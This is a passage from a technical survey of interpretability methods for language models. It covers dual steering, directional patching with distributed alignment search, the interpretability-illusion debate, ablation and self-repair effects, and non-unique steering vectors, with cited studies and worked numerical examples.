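For a small edit v, the change in φ is approximately C(h)v, where C(h) is the covariance of the output vectors when words are drawn with the model's current probabilities. A small step of dual steering therefore solves C(h)v = εr for small ε, so v is proportional to C(h)⁻¹r, which is the least-cost edit for the matrix C(h). At the start of the example, the step points along (1, 0.96). It sharply raises the score of "mother" and slightly lowers that of the much more likely "father". These two effects balance, so "friend" keeps its probability.

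*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this cost as a penalty while optimising steering vectors for a reward. It shows that vᵀC(h)v is the variance of the changes in word scores, weighted by the current probabilities. The cost is zero when every word's score rises by the same amount, because the probabilities don't change. For small edits, half this variance approximates the KL divergence.

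The approximation can be very inaccurate for large edits. If a word has a probability of one in a million, raising its score by 15 increases that probability to 77%. The predicted divergence is about 0.0001 nats, but the actual divergence is 1.45 nats. Dual steering therefore takes small steps and recomputes the covariance after each one. The causal inner product instead uses a single covariance over the whole vocabulary, whatever the model is currently predicting.

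Park and colleagues prove that the full path is optimal, not just each small step. Suppose h' is the activation that, among all those with a given probe reading, minimises the KL divergence between the original and new predictions, with the original probabilities as weights. The gradient of this divergence with respect to h' is φ(h') − φ(h), which must be parallel to r at the minimum, so h' lies on the dual steering path.

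The theorem requires two assumptions to show that this edit also minimises off-target change. First, the probe must fully capture the concept, so that any two activations with the same probe reading give the concept the same probability. Second, the outputs must factorise, which means that words expressing the concept come in pairs, such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt", and every pair has the same odds. If "mother" is three times as likely as "father", then "aunt" must be three times as likely as "uncle".

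Under the second assumption, the total divergence splits into two parts. One is the divergence in the concept, multiplied by the total probability of the pairs before the edit. The other is the off-target divergence, which compares the probabilities of the pairs and of all unrelated words. Under the first assumption, the concept part is the same for every activation with the target reading, so minimising the total minimises the off-target part.

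Neither assumption holds exactly in real models. In the experiments, the target concept was usually less probable under activations on the dual steering path than under natural activations with the same probe reading, which means the probe didn't fully capture the concept.

### The algorithm and its tests

The local step breaks down when the model is nearly certain. If only "father" and "uncle" have appreciable probability, their output vectors don't vary in gender, and no small edit can move φ toward "mother". Park and colleagues therefore add a small number β to the diagonal of the covariance, as in the ridge correction for dual directions. Their algorithm repeats three operations:

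1. Compute C(h) from the current predictions.
2. Solve (C(h) + βI)v = r.
3. Rescale v to unit length and move h a short distance along it.

When the model is nearly certain, the first steps spread probability over more words until the concept starts to vary. Later steps can then follow the probe. Adding βI to the cost formula slightly penalises length in every direction. The tests used β = 0.005 and computed the covariance from only the 20,000 most likely words.

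One set of tests used the language model Gemma-3-4B, with contexts from web text and concepts such as changing a verb to its third-person form or an English word to French. The other used MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images through a softmax over the images. There the concepts included changing yellow objects to green ones, or carrots to broccoli. Park and colleagues compared the two methods at equal probabilities of the target concept, using three measures of off-target change:

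- the total probability of the paired outputs, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence between the off-target probabilities before and after steering
- the change in the ranking of off-target outputs, with more weight on those that were likely at the start

Dual steering generally did better on all three. In one example, the model was likely to continue a sentence about what taxpayers pay "to build and" with "maintain". Plain steering toward the third person shifted much of the probability to "to" at intermediate strengths, while dual steering shifted it directly from "maintain" to "maintains". In an image search steered from cats to dogs, plain steering made a picture with both animals the top result partway through.

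Plain steering sometimes preserved the off-target probabilities about as well as dual steering. This happened when the total probability of the pairs stayed roughly constant, for instance because the model had already given them nearly all the probability. It was common when the steering vector was the difference between mean activations, as expected, since that difference estimates how activations change with the concept and is therefore a natural writing vector. Even then, the ranking of the off-target outputs could shift, and dual steering kept it more stable.

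### Steering before the last layer

Dual steering is defined at the softmax layer, but researchers usually steer much earlier. Wang and colleagues carry its cost back through the network. An early edit v changes the final activation by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian for the current text rather than the average that the Jacobian lens uses. The cost of the edit is then vᵀ(JᵀCJ)v, where C is the softmax covariance, and the probe r becomes Jᵀr. Putting JᵀCJ and Jᵀr into the least-cost formula gives the edit.

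The experiments tested three changes of verb form in three models and compared methods at the same probability of the target form. The table shows the median ratio of each plain method's off-target KL divergence to that of the least-cost edit. For the two larger models, the table covers only early and middle layers.

| Plain steering along | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
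| The carried-back probe, Jᵀr | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| The difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |

The first row isolates the effect of the cost matrix because both edits start from the same probe. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the advantage over plain steering along the probe was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to costs being more even at those layers, which lowers the maximum reduction any correction can achieve.

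Using the softmax covariance at an earlier layer without carrying it back reached only 22–37% of the target probabilities in Llama-3-8B and 13–20% in Qwen3-8B, against 98–100% for the carried-back version. Quemy found a similar mismatch halfway through GPT-2. Keeping the 64 directions that would most affect the output scores if passed straight to the last layer damaged predictions more than keeping the 64 with the highest variance, because the layers in between use other directions.

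These results are good evidence that the least-cost edit reduces the stated off-target cost, even at practical strengths. They are less informative about other side effects, because the test measures nearly the same quantity that the method minimises.

The cost is also insensitive to most directions in activation space. By one measure, 2–17% of directions carried appreciable cost in GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers of the larger models, under 0.2% did, or about eight out of 4,096. An edit can make large changes along the remaining directions with little effect on the next word. But some of these directions may hold information that attention passes to later tokens, and an edit could overwrite it while adding almost nothing to the next-word cost. If the steered model then behaves differently several sentences later, the edit's low cost is not evidence that the target feature was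 responsible.

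## What subspace patching shows about cause

Directional patching tests whether a network relies on a feature by copying one component of an activation from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. If h_b and h_s are the base and source activations at the same layer and position, patching along a unit vector d gives

h' = h_b + ddᵀ(h_s − h_b) = h_b + (d · h_s − d · h_b) d.

This is orthogonal projection with the source's reading along d as the target, instead of zero.

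Patching can avoid the cross-talk that affects ablation if the two inputs differ only in the feature under study. In the running example, suppose the base is a happy text without cats, with activation (0.6, 0.8), and the source is a happy text with cats, with activation (2.6, 0.8). Happiness adds 0.6 to both readings along the cat direction d_1 = (1, 0), so it cancels in the difference, and the patch adds 2d_1. If the source has cats but no happiness, its activation is (2, 0), and the patch adds only 1.4d_1 because happiness no longer cancels.

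### Learning the direction

If the right direction is unknown, distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn one. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as "find the repeated name, then output the other one", and works out what the answer would be if one variable took its value from the source. Training then adjusts d, with the network's weights frozen, to make this answer more likely after the patch. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general form, in which DAS learns an invertible linear map of the activation and swaps a block of the new coordinates. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the patched network gives the intended answer.

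From a successful patch, researchers usually infer that d carries the variable, and they take a larger change in the output as stronger evidence. To see what the size of the change depends on, let Δ = h_s − h_b, and let q be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, which acts as the output's readout vector. For a small patch, the output changes by about

(d · Δ)(q · d).

This is the earlier formula for the effect of an edit on another readout, with d as both the readout vector and the writing vector. For the edit to affect the output, d must overlap with both the changes in activations caused by changing the input and the directions that affect the output. These two overlaps can come from unrelated parts of d.

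### A direction made of two unrelated parts

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call the result an interpretability illusion. Their illusory direction is an equal mix of two perpendicular directions, one disconnected and one dormant. The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The activation along the dormant direction could affect the output but is the same for both inputs. Patching along the mix uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one.

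Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x. Here are the results of patching from x = 5 into x = 1:

| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
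| Patch along the third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch along the mix, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches produce the source's output. The patch along the mix does so by setting the second unit to 2, although that unit is zero for every input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, where John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model correctly completes the sentence with "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers trained DAS to change this name-order signal inside a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The block's 3,072 hidden values feed an output of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected.

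Patching along the DAS direction reduced the log odds of the correct name by 46.7% on average, while patching all the hidden values at once increased them by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched along the rest, the reduction was only 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, which is good evidence that such a direction needn't reflect anything the block has learned.

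### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but dispute the word "illusion". Their main objection is that the test for illusions also rejects the good direction in the three-unit network. Changes along (0, −1, 2) don't affect the output, so the third unit's direction splits into a part with no effect, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using the remainder in the patching formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

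This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along the unit vector in the same direction. Rescaling to unit length removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss worse. The patched hidden units are then (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because a network with one output has only one direction left once we remove everything that doesn't affect the output. The test therefore can't separate good from illusory directions in this network. Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where many directions remain.

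Makelov and colleagues note that their three-unit example depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden layer can turn the illusory direction into the axis that carries x, leaving one of the other axes disconnected and the other dormant. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the network as copying its input in two ways, as in x − x + x. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix values from different components, such as a feed-forward block and the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that the boundaries between components are meaningful because each does a different job.

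The two groups also disagree about the experiments. The feed-forward patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a null result. They note that a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 already halves the log odds. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that consistently halves the log odds matters. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues fairly object that such a direction may only encode "return the source's answer".

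Accuracy scores can't settle whether the feed-forward block plays no part in the task or contains two signals that cancel, one of which the patch isolates. Makelov and colleagues find cancellation unlikely, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many blocks. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of cancellation as evidence of latent causal structure. Even on that view, the patch shows only what the block can do under intervention, and we would need other evidence that the signal affects ordinary outputs.

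### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares each directional patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation is a useful reference because it involves no training.

To first order, its effect is q · Δ, with the gradient q taken midway between h_b and h_s. If we split the activation along perpendicular unit vectors e_1, …, e_n, the effects of the separate patches add up to the same total:

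(e_1 · Δ)(q · e_1) + … + (e_n · Δ)(q · e_n) = q · Δ.

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output back.

In their two-dimensional example, the input changes the activation by Δ = (1, 0), and the output gradient is q = (1, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1, as does patching along (1, 0). The best direction lies halfway between Δ and q, at 22.5 degrees to each:

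| Patch | Movement of the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Best direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular direction, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Patching along the best direction has an extra effect because it moves the second coordinate, which doesn't differ between the inputs. The perpendicular patch moves that coordinate back, so its effect of −0.207 doesn't come from a separate mechanism in the network.

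We can find the maximum for any angle θ between Δ and q. A direction in their plane at angle φ from Δ has the effect |q||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ), which is largest at φ = θ/2. Dividing by the whole-state effect, |q||Δ| cos θ, gives

largest effect / whole-state effect = (1 + 1/cos θ)/2.

Patching the best direction has 1.5 times the first-order effect of patching the whole state at 60 degrees, and 3.38 times at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees, patching the whole state has no first-order effect, but patching the best direction still does. As in the illusion, this direction is an equal mix of one that changes with the input but doesn't affect the output and one that affects the output but doesn't change with the input.

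The excess and the illusion are still different problems. In the three-unit network, θ is about 72 degrees, so the best direction would have 2.08 times the whole-state effect. The third unit's direction and the illusory direction each match the whole-state effect exactly, so comparing effect sizes can't distinguish them.

Overlap between features can also make patching a single direction have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Suppose the output depends on the cat coefficient, measured along the dual direction r_1 = (1, −0.75), and the source adds cats to a happy text, so Δ = (2, 0). Whole-state patching raises the cat coefficient by 2 and leaves happiness unchanged. Patching the most effective single direction, (0.95, −0.32), moves the activation by (1.8, −0.6), which raises the cat coefficient by 2.25 but lowers the happiness coefficient by 0.75. Training DAS to maximise the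 cat reading would therefore favour a direction that also changes happiness. For two unit feature directions with cosine ρ, the maximum ratio of the single-direction effect to the whole-state effect is (1 + 1/√(1 − ρ²))/2, which is 1.125 for a cosine of 0.6 and about 4 for a cosine of 0.99.

With many input pairs, the average effect of patching along d is dᵀMd, where M is the symmetric part of the average of qΔᵀ. The whole-state effect is the sum of M's eigenvalues, and the best direction's effect is the largest eigenvalue. Patching along the best direction therefore has a larger effect than patching the whole state when the other eigenvalues sum to a negative number.

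### How the training objective changes the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account on 90 tasks, using 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the final activation, where whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call that effect T, the total effect, and measure it as the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's.

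They trained DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer. Under cross-entropy, the effect of DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match each pair's total effect, using squared error, its effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%.

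On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, and the angle formula predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. Overlap between features may account for part of this angle, but the experiments don't test that. Patching a single direction doesn't always have a larger effect than patching the whole state. On a task with twenty names, even the best direction fell short of T in every model, because different pairs of answers need different directions. DAS exceeded T there when it could use sixteen or more directions.

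In subject–verb agreement, the median effect still exceeded T when the source changed only the noun's number. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this because the original pairs, such as "senators" and "minister", also changed the noun itself. If the source changes another feature that pushes the output back, a direction that leaves out that feature should have an effect larger than T. The median effect was 1.20–2.14 times T for the new pairs and 1.17–2.09 times T for the original pairs, so changing the noun doesn't explain the excess.

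Patching one word position at a time in six small models covered 18,221 combinations of task, layer and position. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching in 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 times T. In 4,300 combinations, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times T.

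Much of the excess inside the network came from changes in attention. Keeping all later attention weights at their base values removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total whole-state effect. A learned direction can apparently make later positions attend more to the patched word, even when the ordinary change of input does not.

Training with squared error toward T still overshot the whole-state effect inside the network, because a single position usually produces only part of T. When the target was the position's own whole-state effect, the learned effect ended up close to it. This is expected, since the objective penalises any difference from the target, but it shows how much the size of a learned effect depends on the objective. A direction can also exceed the whole-state effect without training. Outside the name task, the difference of means had 0.88 times the whole-state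 effect in total and the average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times.

### Published results and a reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz then re-examined CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS ranks first, with a published score typically two to three times that of whole-state patching. The released code swaps the base and source token positions, which affects 19 tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After they corrected the swap, DAS still scored higher on all 19 affected tasks at the five model sizes they re-ran. The swap therefore doesn't explain DAS's lead, but the lead doesn't show that DAS locates the grammatical variable better, since only DAS has an objective that rewards a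 larger effect.

One of CausalGym's conclusions about the network has better support. CausalGym traced how Pythia-1b passes information from a word like "no" to the position where it predicts "any" or "some", and whole-state patching shows the same path. But in later layers, DAS still showed an effect at the first word, where whole-state patching showed almost none.

The comparison also casts doubt on a high score in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. The paper reports that patching a DAS direction for sentiment at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8%, while patching the whole state at those positions scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code and got 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the score is not reliably above 100%.

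They recommend three steps for reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, either alone or as the amount it adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this whole-state effect, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If only the learned effect is above zero, don't treat it as evidence that the network uses the place.

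They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of T. The first three rows come from a movie review, and the last from a sentence about hearing a doctor say "vaccination".

| Place | DAS effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | DAS effect with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
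| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Final activation | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

The DAS result for "sweet" is consistent with what the network does at that word. At "cherished", nearly all the learned effect is excess and depends on changed attention. At "very", DAS changes the output although whole-state patching doesn't, and attention explains little of the effect.

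The check can miss features that the network uses, because whole-state patching measures only their net effect. If two features at the same place push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts, the whole-state effect is zero even though the network uses both. Tanyel and Ayvaz correctly argue that the output receives only the net effect, but a researcher may want to know about each feature separately. Using input pairs that differ in only one feature reduces this problem.

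### Activations outside the normal range

A patch combines parts of two activations, which can create an activation that no real input produces. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that the same problem arises for nearly any shape except a box aligned with the patched coordinates. They also found that difference-of-means edits, SAE reconstructions and DAS all shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

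Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, a change v with Wv = 0 doesn't alter the result. Later layers might also use only the sign of some value, in which case an unusual size doesn't matter.

The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but respond to the patch. In one example from Grant and colleagues, an activation has four entries, and three units feed a score that is positive for class A and zero for class B. The third unit computes

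max(0, h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − h_4).

The class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is zero for all four. The difference of class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit is now 0.5 and the other two are zero, so the network outputs class A through a unit that no natural class A input activates.

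A hidden change can also affect the output only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context value that pushes the output toward a third class, C. The edited activation gives class A when this value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the edit, the value would have to exceed 1 to produce class C. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

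Grant and colleagues added a second term to the DAS objective to pull each patched activation toward the average natural activation with the same values of the causal variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term reduced the shift away from natural activations without lowering accuracy. They warn that a smaller shift doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how well distance from the nearest natural activation identifies harmful patches. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches depended on them. On a pronoun task, for the three types of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways. Distance was worse than chance at identifying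 successful patches that relied on a pathway, because those patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen's own test restricts later feed-forward neurons to the range of values they take on natural inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches, including ordinary DAS, depended heavily on values outside these ranges. But when DAS in Qwen2.5-7B had to avoid its usual direction and the activations' main axes of variation, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement appeared to rely on such values.

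These low rates are reassuring about only one type of hidden pathway. The same test caught 80–94% of the patches that relied on easily detected planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of patches whose planted pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. The test also restricts only feed-forward neurons at the last position, so it would miss most of the attention changes that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

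### Which conclusions survive

None of these objections refutes the claim that a direction can control an output. If patching along d reliably changes "he" to "she" on new texts, then patching along d is sufficient for that change in those contexts, whatever pathway produces it.

If whole-state patching changes the output, some difference between the two inputs affects the output through the patched location during the network's ordinary computation. The input pairs determine what this difference could be. If the inputs in a pair differ in both a noun and its number, patching can't show which difference mattered.

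Showing that the network itself uses a particular direction requires evidence of how the network writes to it and reads from it. Makelov and colleagues provide this for a DAS direction in GPT-2's residual stream. It is written to by the attention heads that earlier work had identified as the source of the name-order signal. It also has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads that copy the name are most sensitive. Removing the part of the DAS direction that these later heads do not read reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Patching the whole state at the same place had an effect of 123.6%, so the DAS direction's larger effect is not further evidence that the network uses it, but the other evidence is good.

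A change in the intended output can't show that a direction carries only one concept. In the cat example, the direction with the largest effect on the cat reading also lowers happiness, but it would score highest if only the cat reading were measured. Showing that a concept has been isolated requires measuring other features separately. RAVEL, a benchmark about facts such as a city's country and language, does this by also scoring whether a patch leaves the other attributes unchanged.

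## What ablation and steering show about cause

Whole-state patching compares a learned edit with a difference the network really computes. Ablation and steering have no such reference, so their results are easier to overread. When an edit aimed at the cat feature changes a model's output, a researcher might draw any of three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

- Edit claim: this edit changes the output.
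- Contribution claim: the cat feature's own contribution changed the output in the unedited run.
- Use claim: the network uses the cat feature for this behaviour.

### One edit, three claims

Suppose the behaviour is ending a sentence with an exclamation mark, and a later layer scores it by the dot product of the activation with the happiness direction d_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The cat direction is d_1 = (1, 0), so the text with cats and happiness has activation h = 2d_1 + d_2 = (2.6, 0.8) and a score of 2.2. Happiness contributes 1 of this and cats contribute 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

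Subtracting 2d_1 lowers the score by exactly 1.2, which supports both the edit claim and the contribution claim. Cats did influence the score, even if only through overlap.

Projecting out d_1 lowers the score by 1.56. The extra 0.36 comes from happiness, which also has a component along d_1. Projection still lowers the score by 0.36 in a happy text without cats, so the edit claim is true there even though the contribution claim is false. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of effect spoofing, where the replacement value gives later layers misleading information in addition to removing what the component carried. To reduce spoofing, the paper replaces a component with the constant that harms performance least, and attributes any further harm from other replacements to spoofing.

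Saying how much a feature contributed requires a definite coefficient for that feature. If the text were formal instead of happy, cats would have contributed 2.6 × 0.6 = 1.56, and projection would have given the right answer. Thresholds also complicate the claim. Suppose the layer subtracts 1.5 from the reading and sets negative results to zero, which gives an output of 0.7. Removing either cats or happiness alone takes the output to zero, so each feature accounts for all of the output, and their contributions add up to twice the total.

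Neither ablation nor steering supports the claim that the layer uses the happiness feature. The layer responds to the happiness reading, and it would respond the same way to any other feature with the same overlap.

### What evidence of use looks like

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show what stronger evidence involves. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to apply a series of moves to a state and write down the state after each move. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At this bit's token, they edited the activation to represent the opposite value but left the printed token unchanged.

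In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. An edit that only pushed the model toward one answer would fail this test, because the right answer depends on the move. A similar test for the cat feature would be to make one edit and then ask the model several questions, such as which animal the text mentions and what sound it makes.

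Shih and colleagues also tested ordinary steering vectors, built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. One made Llama-3.1-8B translate English into Spanish, and another made Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense. The vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on prompts that demonstrate the task and its activations on prompts with shuffled answers. At full length, they produced 82% and 54% of the effect of patching in the correct activation at every remaining layer, but less than 2% when scaled down to the typical difference. Adding the vectors therefore does change the model's output, but we learn little from this about how the model does the task at that layer without steering. The researchers chose one setting per model in which steering worked well, so we don't know how common such large ratios are.

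### When an ablation changes nothing

A null result can be as misleading as a positive one. Dual writing aimed at the cats feature leaves the exclamation score at 2.2, even though cats had contributed 1.2 of that, so the unchanged score could be misread as evidence that cats contributed nothing.

Ablating a feature can also leave a behaviour unchanged because another feature is enough to produce it. Suppose the model adds an exclamation mark whenever the happiness reading is above 0.9. Removing cats leaves a reading of 1.0 and removing happiness leaves 1.2, so neither ablation alone changes the output, but removing both does.

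*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) measured this kind of redundancy among the blocks of an image classifier. Replacing any one block's output with its average lowered accuracy by at most 1.13 percentage points. Replacing all six attention blocks at once lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Disturbances of the same size, with their entries shuffled in the same way across the blocks of each stage, together lowered accuracy by only 2.5 times the sum of their separate effects. So most of the excess came from losing what the blocks jointly carried.

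Later layers can also offset an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer can cause another to compensate. Some of this compensation comes from normalisation, which scales up what remains of an activation after the ablation has shortened it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average.

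In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of the apparent repair can occur without any reaction to the damage. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false, in which one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. They weakened and reversed the signal in these neurons by graded amounts and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. The contributions of 68 changed reliably and almost linearly with the signal. Fifty-two of these directions were counterweights, which push harder against the verdict as the signal grows. Ablating the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change they examined. The evidence that counterweights exist is good, but it comes mainly from one task, and the researchers selected directions that write words for truth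 or falsity.

Ablating a feature that the network uses can leave the output unchanged, because the ablation's effects can cancel. The vector r_1 = (1, −0.75) reads the cat coefficient, and r_2 = (0, 1.25), which equals d_2 − 0.6r_1, correctly reads the happiness coefficient. Suppose one later unit reads happiness along d_2, and another corrects that reading by subtracting 0.6 times the cat coefficient. If the cat coefficient is 2, ablating cats lowers the first unit's output by 1.2 and also removes a correction of 1.2, so the total stays the same. Freezing the correcting unit at its original output during the ablation would reveal that the network uses the cat feature, because the total would then fall by 1.2.

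The strength, or dose, of an ablation also matters. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 for true statements and 2 for matching false ones. For a true statement, setting the neuron to zero moves it twice as far as making the statement false would. Ahmad and colleagues therefore describe zero, mean and resample ablation (which uses a value from another input) as uncontrolled doses. Testing several doses shows whether a null result depends on an unusual dose.

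Finally, a test may have too little data to detect an effect. To claim that an effect is absent, a researcher should choose the largest effect that would count as negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. Kousar and Zia did this with a margin of 0.10 percentage points.

### Many vectors, one behaviour

Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. In the running example, adding (1.67, 0) along cats, (0, 1.25) along formality or (0.6, 0.8) along happiness raises the exclamation score by 1. Any two of these vectors differ by a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d_2 and so doesn't change the score.

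Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to whole models. For a small strength α, adding αv changes the word scores by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the activation. If Jv_0 = 0, then v and v + v_0 have the same effect. They assume that:

- the network is smooth enough for this approximation
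- the prompts vary enough to reveal different levels of the trait
- steering can affect the output at all

Besides these assumptions, the conclusion requires a nonzero v_0 with Jv_0 = 0, which isn't guaranteed because models have more output words than activation dimensions. J also varies with the prompt, and their definition of equivalence covers every prompt, so the same v_0 would have to work for all of them. An approximate version is much more plausible, because Wang and colleagues found that only a tiny share of directions in the early and middle layers of larger models has much effect on the next word.

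Their experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, and scored the answers with automatic classifiers. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector changed the scores by an average of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also compared steering with differences of means to steering with the main axis of variation in the same activations. The two kinds of vector had cosines between −0.54 and +0.32 with each other, but the scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

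These results show that quite different vectors can get similar trait scores, but they are weak evidence that the outputs are the same. In a separate test, adding a vector as long as the steering vector changed the word scores by 54–105% as much as steering itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this change was smaller than the one from replacing the steering vector with a random vector (0.67–0.73 times as large in Qwen). But swapping one vector for a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the added vector had no special property. In another test, differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the size of the null space from how activations vary, without checking that the directions in which activations vary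 little also have little effect on the output.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, provide better evidence against uniqueness. They studied a vector that makes Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users' false claims, and compared it with 960 other directions. They set the strength of each direction to change predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence.

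| Average cosine with the steering vector | Effect, relative to the steering vector |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 1 | 100% |

Direction matters, since nearly opposite vectors have the opposite effect. But vectors about 73 degrees away from the original still produce almost three quarters of its effect. A researcher who found one of these vectors first might have treated it as the direction for the behaviour. The table pools directions built in different ways and covers only one behaviour at one layer, so the exact percentages may not hold in other cases.

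### Detecting a property and controlling it

Sadeghi and Becker's best truthfulness probes detected well but steered poorly. A probe can even detect a feature perfectly and have no effect on the measured output when used to steer. In the running example, r_1 recovers the cat coefficient exactly, but adding r_1 leaves the exclamation score unchanged because r_1 · d_2 = 0.

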